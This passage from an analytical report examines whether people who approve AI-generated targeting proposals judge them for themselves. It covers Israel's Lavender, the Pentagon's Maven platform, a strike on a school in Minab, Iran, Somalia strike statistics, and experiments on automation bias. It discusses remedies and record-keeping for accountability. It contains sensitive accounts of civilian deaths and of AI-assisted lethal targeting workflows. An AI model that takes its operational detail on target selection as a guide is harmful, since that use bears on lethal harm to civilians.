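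The Israeli army rejects much of this account. It told the *Guardian* in April 2024 that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that it was a list of people whom soldiers could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

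One part of the denial is hard to reconcile with what an Israeli officer had said in public. In a lecture at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, which the *Guardian* later reported, the head of an AI unit in military intelligence said his team had used machine learning in 2021 to find unknown members of Hamas. The team started from known members, looked at the people around them, ranked the results and set a threshold. He said this had produced more than 200 new targets during the fighting, and he stressed that people made the decisions. The system he described predicts who belongs to an armed group, although he did not call it Lavender and was describing an earlier war.

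The army's description of Lavender as a database may be compatible with the officers' description, since a database can contain a calculated score. Both sides agree that a person approved each target, but they differ on whether targets were examined independently. The army cites a rule and the officers describe what they did, so both accounts could be accurate if officers ignored the rule or satisfied it with a glance. Six anonymous officers cannot establish how common the 20-second check was. Still, they speak against their own interest, and the army has released neither the directives nor any figures on how many proposals its analysts rejected.

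### Iran: the official account

American officials describe their own practice in similar terms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," and added that AI was not making lethal decisions. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop, and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. The directive requires only appropriate human judgment, which is a weaker standard than having an operator in the loop.

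No evidence contradicts Hegseth's statement about Iran, but the statement covers only the last step. Several sources familiar with the operations told Lyngaas that tools such as Claude had sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders far faster than people could. Central Command has confirmed that it uses a variety of AI tools, and told Manson that they cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. It has not named Maven, but Manson's reporting does. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. The Reuters story it links to is dated 20 March, nearly three weeks before Manson gave a total of just over 12,000 targets, so the origin of the 13,500 figure is uncertain. Manson also cautions that AI is not necessarily the reason for the large number of targets.

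Nobody outside the military knows who approved an ordinary strike in this campaign, how long the approver took or what she saw. Outsiders know some of these details only for a strike that went badly wrong.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, the United States hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, with at least one Tomahawk cruise missile. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a death toll of at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a later UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

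The building stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the branch of Iran's forces that helps control the Strait of Hormuz. It had once been inside the base's perimeter. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International study of satellite images that found a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. Anyone who compared a recent image with an old one could have seen that the site had changed.

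The preliminary findings in early March were that outdated targeting information was to blame. In May it was still unclear whether AI had played any part. The fullest account came in September, when Bloomberg published an investigation based on officials who knew of the Pentagon's internal inquiry. NDTV's *Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped* summarises how the school became a target. Before the war, Central Command had to find targets whose destruction would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and sites belonging to the Guard's navy ranked high. American records still classified the school as one of those sites. Staff entered it into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day.

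Officials also told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on Maven's AI to identify targets and plan the opening attack. Investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, according to an October Bloomberg report carried by the Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article that draws on the same investigation, adds staffing cuts to these causes, including cuts at the office that worked on protecting civilians.

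On this account, people, not the AI, had wrongly recorded the school as a military site years before, and nobody had corrected the record. A human staff working from the same record could well have put the school on its target list too. The software seems to have carried the old classification forward and returned it as a recommendation, which looks like a fresh conclusion. In the older process, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff and lawyers reviewed a target, and any of them might have asked for a current picture. Over-reliance would mean that they did not ask because Maven had already recommended the site.

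The details that would show whether that happened in this case remain secret. The Pentagon has not said who approved the target or how long that person spent on it. It is also not known whether the file included a recent image. Planners selected the target before the war began, so their own side caused any shortage of time.

David Petraeus, the retired general and former CIA director, answered a question about the school at a conference in October. He called the strike a human judgment that AI had helped with, and said, "That was not the machine making the decision, I believe." The words "I believe" matter because he did not claim inside knowledge of the case. His remark is compatible with Bloomberg's story, whose sources were describing how the target reached the person who decided, although NDTV presents the two as different stories.

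The official findings may take some time to appear. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report in July that the military had delayed reviewing the intelligence behind the strike. A separate investigation began in March, and by October officials said it had been nearly complete for months. But Hegseth's advisers told colleagues they planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing and there was nothing to announce. Both houses of Congress have considered provisions that would force the Pentagon to hand over the report, which does not appear to be public as of late November 2026.

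Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* quotes President Trump as saying in June, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty." The best evidence so far that AI contributed to the strike comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished inquiry. Their account is more specific than anything the Pentagon has said publicly, and the Pentagon has not released the document that would confirm or refute it.

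### A vehicle near Barisha

An older case shows how little a machine proposal may contain. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Three farm workers were driving home about 300 metres away. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, draws on Manson's book to show that Maven was in use that night. Most surveillance was aimed at the compound, and Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. Two of the men died. The third, whom Shabibi calls Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

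The software correctly detected a vehicle, but a detection doesn't show who is inside or what they intend. If Barakat's account is true, someone made that judgment, presumably from how close the vehicle was to the raid, and got it wrong. How long the commander took to decide is not public. The American military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR but never released the results.

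The software may also have changed the outcome by drawing attention to the vehicle. If nobody had noticed it, nobody would have had to decide what to do about it. Detecting vehicles could also protect people, for instance if the software detected a family car near a target in time to stop a strike. Finding out which happens more often would require evidence from many strikes.

### Somalia: strikes before and after Maven

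According to Manson, Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi's analysis, which Airwars and The Intercept published together on 18 November 2026, uses Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the country to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results. The deaths per strike below are calculated from its figures.

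| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher number of deaths per strike. Shabibi points out that one would expect more strikes from a system meant to find more targets faster, but a commander who wanted to intensify the campaign could have ordered them without any AI.

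The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weaker evidence than it looks. The rounded shares imply that roughly 9 of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians, and at least 31 of the 153 later ones. If the risk had stayed the same, a gap of that size would still appear by chance about one time in four.

Several other changes in 2017 could each have raised civilian deaths. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that the Trump administration declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" about three months after taking office. Commanders could then attack anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabab. Previously, the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Fewer agencies vetted strikes beforehand. Shabibi adds that the earlier rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Shabibi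 also reports that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors.

The timing makes it even harder to separate the new rules' effect from Maven's. The rules took effect around spring 2017, so they covered about the last eight months of the "before" period. If they led to more deaths immediately, the comparison understates their effect, and Maven's apparent effect shrinks. If commanders needed months to act on them, much of the increase would come after December and appear to be caused by Maven.

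In one strike from the later period, people misidentified civilians without any known help from a machine. On 1 April 2018, an American drone hit a pickup truck and killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes the military's own inquiry. Members of a special operations task force, some of them inexperienced, watched live video of everybody who got into the truck and logged their movements, but mistook the woman and child for an adult man. The inquiry found that they had followed standard procedure. The published account mentions loosened rules of engagement but not Maven, though the deaths fall in the period that the Airwars comparison labels as after Maven's arrival.

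Airwars' data also has limits. Its sources include statements by U.S. Africa Command, local and international news, photographs, social media posts and internal military documents (The Intercept, 2020), and researchers using them have to decide which armed force carried out each strike. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that because several forces operate in Somalia, broad criteria risk attributing other countries' attacks to the United States. Narrow criteria would miss covert American strikes, which Washington has at times portrayed as the work of others.

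The choice of criteria probably affected the totals. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates at least 91 civilian deaths over nearly 19 years, counting only incidents with fair evidence or American confirmation. The November analysis counts at least 104 in four years, so it must either include reports with weaker evidence or use revised data. Such reports are not necessarily false, but local journalists may have covered strikes more closely as the campaign grew, which alone would increase the count.

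Manson also writes that the first generation of Maven's models detected objects with an accuracy below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, in new terrain under uncertain conditions. The analysis does not apply those figures to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there, which made its terrain less new to them than most. The attitude that Manson records is more telling. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and Manson writes that the risks of getting things wrong there were lower, by which she means the risks to the operation.

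Shabibi concedes that the secrecy makes firm conclusions about AI's role nearly impossible. The analysis shows that civilian deaths rose after Maven arrived, but not that Maven caused the increase. It also shows that Maven's advocates have no evidence from Somalia that the software made strikes more accurate. A proper test would compare strikes made with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. Only the Pentagon could run that test, because it keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted.

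The published analysis contains no response from the Pentagon. American forces have confirmed five civilian deaths across the whole campaign in Somalia. Palantir, which joined Project Maven after Google left in 2018, replied that its technology is critical to deterring wars and to protecting civilians when wars happen, but it offered no figures for Somalia.

### Ukraine

In Ukraine, the interval between a proposal and an attack can be as short as the checks that Abraham's sources described, but the approver often has better evidence. Ukrainian forces use software to spot vehicles and guns in drone video. Some attack drones also lock on to an object the pilot has selected and steer themselves over the last few hundred metres, in case jamming cuts the radio link. The pilot usually sees live pictures of a particular vehicle, close to a front line that most civilians have left. If the software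 has marked a tractor as a tank, she has a fair chance of noticing the mistake within seconds. An approver could not tell from a name on Lavender's list whether the man had joined Hamas, and the planners who listed the school in Minab would have needed a newer picture.

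## Do people who approve machine proposals judge for themselves?

Approvers need evidence against a proposal to catch a mistake in it, but they may not use that evidence even when they have it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. Psychologists have also found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice when they would do better to take it. Much of the legal and ethical writing on military AI assumes that automation bias will prevail. Experiments with civilians tend to support that assumption, but recent experiments with cadets and soldiers mostly do not.

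### When an approval carries information

Suppose an AI system proposes 100 targets and 90 of them are right, the share that Israeli officers reported for Lavender. An approver accepts 98% of the right ones. How much her approval improves accuracy depends on how many of the ten wrong ones she also accepts. If she accepts 90% of them, she approves 88.2 right targets and 9 wrong ones on average, so 90.7% of approved targets are right (88.2 ÷ 97.2). If the army struck every proposed target without her approval, 90% would be right. If she accepts only 30% of the wrong ones, 96.7% of approved targets are right (88.2 ÷ 91.2).

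| Approver | Right targets approved, of 90 | Wrong targets approved, of 10 | Share of approved targets that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Accepts 98% of right proposals and 90% of wrong ones | 88.2 | 9 | 90.7% |
| Accepts 98% of right proposals and 30% of wrong ones | 88.2 | 3 | 96.7% |
| Accepts 70% of both | 63 | 7 | 90% |

The approver in the last row distrusts the machine and rejects three proposals in ten, but she cannot tell good ones from bad. She rejects more than anyone else in the table, yet a target she approves is no more likely to be right than one she rejects. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't prove careful judgment. The measure that matters is the gap between how often she accepts right proposals and how often she accepts wrong ones. Nobody can observe that gap during a war, because nobody yet knows which proposals are wrong. An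 army could estimate it by planting false proposals among the real ones, as airport security services do when they project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens.

### Experiments with civilians and doctors

The most troubling results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, they answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. Participants had been warned that the robot could make mistakes, but they did not know that its answers were random.

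In the first experiment, with 135 people at a university, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% at first to 53.8% after a disagreement. In the second, with 423 people online, participants reversed their answer 67.3% of the time, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

These participants had little more than a faint memory to rely on, and they rated their initial confidence at only about 55 out of 100. In the second experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Given those beliefs, changing their answers was sensible. Their mistake was to believe in the robot's skill without any evidence. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying threats, so their percentages cannot be applied to an operations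 room.

Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, and Lauren Kahn used a task that participants could check for themselves. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to relying on it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course in AI might therefore be worse than no training.

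Expertise in a task only partly protects people from being misled by a machine's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Unlike Holbrook's participants, the radiologists had the evidence on the screen the whole time.

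### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft from its wings and tail. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the researchers estimated the chance of switching to a wrong AI answer at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

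The cadets also sensibly took into account how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that it had been through extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a program or a person made almost no difference.

Part of the cadets' advantage may come from being better at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the researchers cannot tell whether West Point's training produced it or West Point attracts people who are harder to sway.

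Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. The 45% figure is probably too high. For the cadets, it is based on 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easy rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 easy rounds × 4 of the 9 experimental conditions ≈ 524). Advice that is randomly right or wrong would contradict a person's first answer in only about half of those rounds. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which cadets had nothing to change because they had already answered correctly and the AI agreed.

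The largest experiments with military personnel come from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface of a targeting system in military use and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on intelligence they were told came from either an AI system or human officers. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants approved more strikes when told the source was human, especially when many civilians were at risk, and that he and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. The difference disappeared when participants saw more detailed information. His summary does not give the size of the difference, and he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

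The result is evidence against the claim that soldiers defer to machines by reflex. It does not show that they judged well, because comparing approval rates doesn't test whether participants could tell a right proposal from a wrong one. The indiscriminate rejecter in the table above would also count as averse to algorithms. The security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted the abstract in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), and one of his readers wondered whether the participants took more care because they knew that researchers were watching. Another noted from the paper's tables that people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, the decision on the same proposal could depend on who was on duty.

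Aversion also requires an approver to know that a machine is involved. Reports to senior leaders in the Israeli army did not indicate whether intelligence came from human analysts or from software, according to an article carried by the NZ Herald.

Trainee officers in Australia seem to have ignored the machine's labels. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 of them short films in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). The trainees controlled a remote gun and could fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some films carried labels like those from image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions.

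It is reassuring that the wrong labels did not seem to mislead the trainees, but disappointing that accurate ones did not help more. In one set of films, the trainees were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, and an accurate label did not significantly help. They may have disregarded the labels because the researchers had warned them that labels could be inaccurate. With 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. The trainees could see the stranger for themselves, which an approver working from a list of names cannot do.

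Evidence on more senior officers comes mostly from surveys. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at American war colleges to rate imaginary AI systems for high-level decisions, and found that their trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. Their trust seems discriminating, but Lushenko (2023) had warned in an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, that officers can approve such technologies without trusting them.

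### Advice about values, and the sense of responsibility

Approvers also have to weigh lives, and no label on a screen can settle that judgment. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets do command exercises for three months, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. Each cadet then considered an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths. The options ranged from saving all the civilians, with 6 million deaths, to saving all the soldiers, with 4 million.

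After the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The proportion was almost the same whether the adviser was a robot or a human. The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 ended where they had started. The advice changed the emphasis but added no facts, so the cadets' views on civilian lives look rather unsettled. Every cadet received advice, though, so the study cannot show how many would have changed their minds because somebody asked them again.

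Researchers have seldom measured directly how responsible an officer feels when a machine advises her. Some writers fear what Dobos and colleagues call moral buffering, in which a person relies on a machine's recommendation partly to spare herself guilt if the decision turns out badly. Related experiments suggest that she may also go along with it to avoid blame from others. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes one in which people judged a drone pilot who could either launch a strike that endangered a child or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack. They held the pilot far more responsible for cancelling than for launching. An officer who expects that reaction has a reason to approve, and a high score from the machine on file would make a refusal even harder to defend.

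Military life may also weaken people's sense of agency, the feeling that they caused an effect by their own action. Psychologists measure it indirectly by asking people to estimate the delay between the action and the effect, because people with a stronger sense of agency tend to perceive a shorter delay. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, civilians gave longer estimates when they followed orders than when they chose freely, while junior cadets gave long estimates in both cases. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* reports that officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed an order, even for a good purpose. These experiments involved human orders and no AI, and delay estimates are very indirect evidence about moral responsibility, but the results do suggest that refusing may come less naturally to officers than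 official descriptions of human control imply.

### How far these tasks resemble targeting

The machines in the experiments were often wrong. The robot in Holbrook's study did no better than chance, half of the AI advice in the aircraft task was wrong, and so were 12 of the last 40 suggestions given to the radiologists. An army would be unlikely to field software with error rates that high. Yet a more accurate system may be harder to supervise. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more errors of over-reliance when automation is consistently accurate than when its quality varies.

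A tired approver may also be overconfident. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, people searched for undersea threats with and without automatic cues. The cues did not improve their performance at times of day when they were alert. With cues, their detection held up as they grew tired, but they became more confident in their false alarms.

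The experiments test individuals, but officers work under instructions. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote them. The 20-second checks reported for Lavender may also have followed from officers' instructions, in which case officers less prone to automation bias would have checked just as quickly.

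Participants also saw all the possible answers to their question. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that the deeper danger is that a commander never sees some options, because the workflow has narrowed the choice before she knows she has one. This differs from automation bias, in which she sees the alternatives but gives them too little weight. It resembles the farmhouse case, where the visits that would have cleared the pump repairer never appeared on the screen.

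Finally, the experiments mostly score a decision as correct if it matches what the target really was. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and Shereshevsky notes that armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they cannot attack everything. He worries that software that produces lawful targets quickly will erode this restraint. An approver who accepts 98% of correct proposals scores well in the table even if she never asks whether a lawful strike is worth making.

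### How much time judgment takes

Maven's reported capacity is 5,000 potential targets a day. Reviewing that many would take about 28 hours at 20 seconds each, 417 hours at five minutes each, and 2,500 hours at 30 minutes each. The last figure is a full eight-hour shift for more than 300 people.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that, with Maven's help, an American army corps used 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If those 20 people spent eight hours only reviewing 5,000 items, they would have just under two minutes per item, while 2,000 people would have more than three hours.

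Only some of the items that a system processes need a decision about a strike. American forces hit roughly 300 targets a day in the 2026 war against Iran. Spending half an hour on each would take 150 hours, which 19 people could manage in a shift. On these figures, an army that sets its own pace could examine each strike properly.

The other 4,700 items are the harder problem. Officers need time to discard them by hand. If the software ranks the items and officers start from the top, the software has made most of the selection, and careful review of the 300 they review will not reveal what it ranked too low. For example, a poor ranking might direct attention to a marginal target beside a school when a better one stood in open country.

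### What machine advice can add

Unaided human judgment is a poor standard to defend. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgment, so a crew more willing to trust the system would not have fired.

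Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that handing technical detail to a system could, in a perfect world, leave its users more time for larger questions such as compliance with the law of war. But if commanders use the saved time for more strikes, approvers won't gain any time for those questions.

Machine advice helps most when it gives the approver information they lack. A program that detects a child at the edge of the video, or a phone that changed hands last month, gives the major a reason to look again. But both the Israeli and the Australian results suggest that soldiers might ignore such good advice. If an army trained its officers only to resist the machine's advice, they could reject its correct warnings as well as its errors.

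### Remedies

Governments mention training more than any other remedy. By October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration that calls for training people who use or approve military AI, partly to reduce automation bias. The West Point results are consistent with military education helping, but they do not prove that it does. Experience reduced the radiologists' errors without eliminating them, and the nine-country survey suggests that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in machines. Training that includes wrong proposals and shows people afterwards which ones they missed seems more promising than lectures about bias, because neither the drone players nor an officer approving strikes normally learns which answers were wrong.

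Some designers instead try to make people think before they see or accept advice, for instance by having the machine withhold it until the person asks. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced over-reliance on AI in planning healthy meals. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to engage critically with the advice and check it independently. Asking for written reasons applies the same idea, although an officer in a hurry can copy the machine's reasons.

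People who record their own answer first can still defer to a machine. Holbrook's participants answered first and rated their confidence, then reversed most of the answers that the robot disputed. The West Point cadets also answered first, but they rarely accepted wrong advice. The likely reason is that the cadets could look at the wings and tail, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory. Requiring approvers to give reasons works best when the file contains evidence they can examine.

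Another safeguard is to hide the machine's score, which can sway an approver's judgment. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly shuffled the possible matches that fingerprint examiners normally receive in a computer's ranked order. The order still influenced how the examiners spent their time. People may also average a score with their own opinion, as the title of *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* indicates. An approver who thinks it 40% likely that a man is a fighter, and then sees a score of 90%, might settle on 65%. If the score is based on the same visits to launch sites that she has just considered, she has counted them twice. Hiding a well-tested score entirely would waste information, so a sensible compromise is to reveal it after she has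 made her own assessment.

Explanations have mixed effects. In the Israeli experiments, more detail about the source data made people as willing to accept the machine's intelligence as a human officer's, and the authors say it led to more thoughtful evaluation. But *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* notes that a fluent explanation can make advice more credible even when the reasoning behind it is weak. A list of a man's visits that the approver can check would help her more than a confident paragraph about why he is dangerous.

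Independent second review has the clearest theoretical case, but apparently no published study has tested it in targeting. Suppose 90 of 100 proposals are right, and two officers must both approve each one. If each officer accepts 98% of right proposals and 30% of wrong ones, and they judge independently, they approve about 86 right proposals and 0.9 wrong ones on average. An approved target is then right 99% of the time, though about two more right targets are missed than with one officer. If each officer instead accepts 90% of wrong proposals, adding the second raises accuracy only from 90.7% to 91.4%. A second officer who simply trusts the first adds nothing. The officers also need different evidence to judge independently, as did the analyst checking the machine's list.

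## What does a record of approval prove, and who answers for a wrong strike?

After a wrong strike, an investigator has to find out what the approver saw, what others told her and why she went ahead. Memories fade and people protect themselves, so the investigator depends heavily on what the army wrote down at the time.

### What armies write down

American strikes produce several kinds of record. A target file holds the evidence about a person or place. For planned strikes, staff use a set method to estimate how many civilians an attack would kill, and file the result. Lawyers give advice, either in writing or aloud in the operations room. The order may be a signed list, a chat message or a few words over the radio. There is usually video, and software can log who opened which file and when.

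Outsiders have learned this mostly from strikes that went wrong. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. Central Command later released a redacted investigation of more than 3,000 pages that traced the crew's mistake almost minute by minute. The military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria are much thinner. The *New York Times* published more than 1,300 of them in December 2021, after the paper and the journalist Azmat Khan obtained them through information requests and lawsuits. The paper reported that investigators had visited the strike site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two.

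The military can therefore reconstruct a strike in detail when it chooses to, but outsiders don't know what records it keeps of an ordinary strike that involves AI. No Maven log appears to be public, so they can't tell whether the platform stores the score a reviewer saw, the model version or how long an entry stayed open. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the Pentagon, when pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, replied that it could not determine whether AI had played a part. If that account is accurate, perhaps nobody logged the software's contribution, AI is now involved in so many steps that the question has no simple answer, or officials did not look very hard.

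Even a good record is useless to the public if it is secret. On 3 May 2023 an American drone killed Lotfi Hassan Misto, a 56-year-old farmer, in northwest Syria. Officials first said the strike had killed a senior al-Qaeda figure, then said they were no longer confident that it had. Just Security's *Death by Drones* points out that the evidence against Misto was classified, so nobody could check what the Pentagon knew or thought it knew. A year later Central Command admitted it had mistaken a civilian for its target. It also said the strike had complied with the law of war, which outsiders could not check either.

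A good log would quickly settle many of the questions that Congress asks after a strike. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) quotes a letter in which more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school in Minab as a target, whether a human had verified it, and at what point people review the software's output.

### Whether the law requires a record

Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions but not to record them. States must investigate suspected war crimes, which is difficult without records, but no treaty specifies what a targeting record must contain.

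American law comes closer, because federal agencies must document their decisions. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, the National Archives has told agencies to keep records of their AI use and its results when they rely on it to make decisions. This appears to cover a headquarters that approves a strike because of a score. But it is general advice for every agency, and it doesn't specify whether the record must include what the approver looked at.

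A separate federal law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties, with uniform standards for recording data about them. That law deals with harm after a strike has happened, and it may never apply if nobody reports a victim or the military counts him as a fighter.

Senators proposed more specific rules in 2026, and Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares their bills. Mark Kelly's would require the Pentagon to retain records relating to targeting decisions. Kirsten Gillibrand's would require documentation and audits for high-consequence uses of AI. Adam Schiff's would name an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements. Because one commander could be named for a whole class, he could answer for thousands of strikes he never considered individually. The analysis finds that the bills give little guidance on what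 information the military would have to keep to reconstruct a decision.

The defence bills before the two chambers of Congress in July would partly address this problem. The Senate bill would create a repository of failures involving autonomous weapons and military AI. The House bill would extend Directive 3000.09 to software that supports or influences decisions to use force, and would require auditability and traceability. An analyst at the Hudson Institute called that extension a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Congress usually settles the final text in December or January.

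### Two records of the farmhouse strike

Suppose the pump repairer's brother complains and the army appoints an investigator. In one version of the case she finds a single line with the major's name, the time 21:12 and the word "approved". In another version she finds a full page:

- Delegation: an order of 3 June lets the major approve strikes on rocket crews in this district for thirty days, with up to five expected civilian deaths each.
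- Evidence shown: three visits by the man's phone to launch fields, and live video of him loading tubes onto a truck.
- Software: version 4.2 of the model, a score of 0.94 and a threshold of 0.90.
- Time: six minutes with the file open, of which 15 seconds were on the page of visits.
- Doubts: a sergeant asked whether the tubes could be irrigation pipe. The major asked for a closer picture, but the camera could not provide one.
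- Reasons: "Repeated presence at launch sites, now loading launch tubes."

The table sets out what the investigator could learn from each.

| Question | One-line record | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the strike? | Somebody using the major's login | The same, but the sergeant can confirm that it was her |
| Did she have the power to approve it? | Unknown | Yes, if the order of 3 June is genuine |
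| Did software propose the man? | Unknown | Yes |
| What did she see before deciding? | Unknown | Three visits and the video |
| Did anybody object? | Unknown | A sergeant raised a doubt |
| Why did the man score 0.94? | Unknown | Engineers can investigate if the army kept that version and its data |
| Did she judge the evidence for herself? | Unknown | To some extent, since she asked for a better picture |
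| Did he belong to a rocket crew? | Unknown | Unknown |

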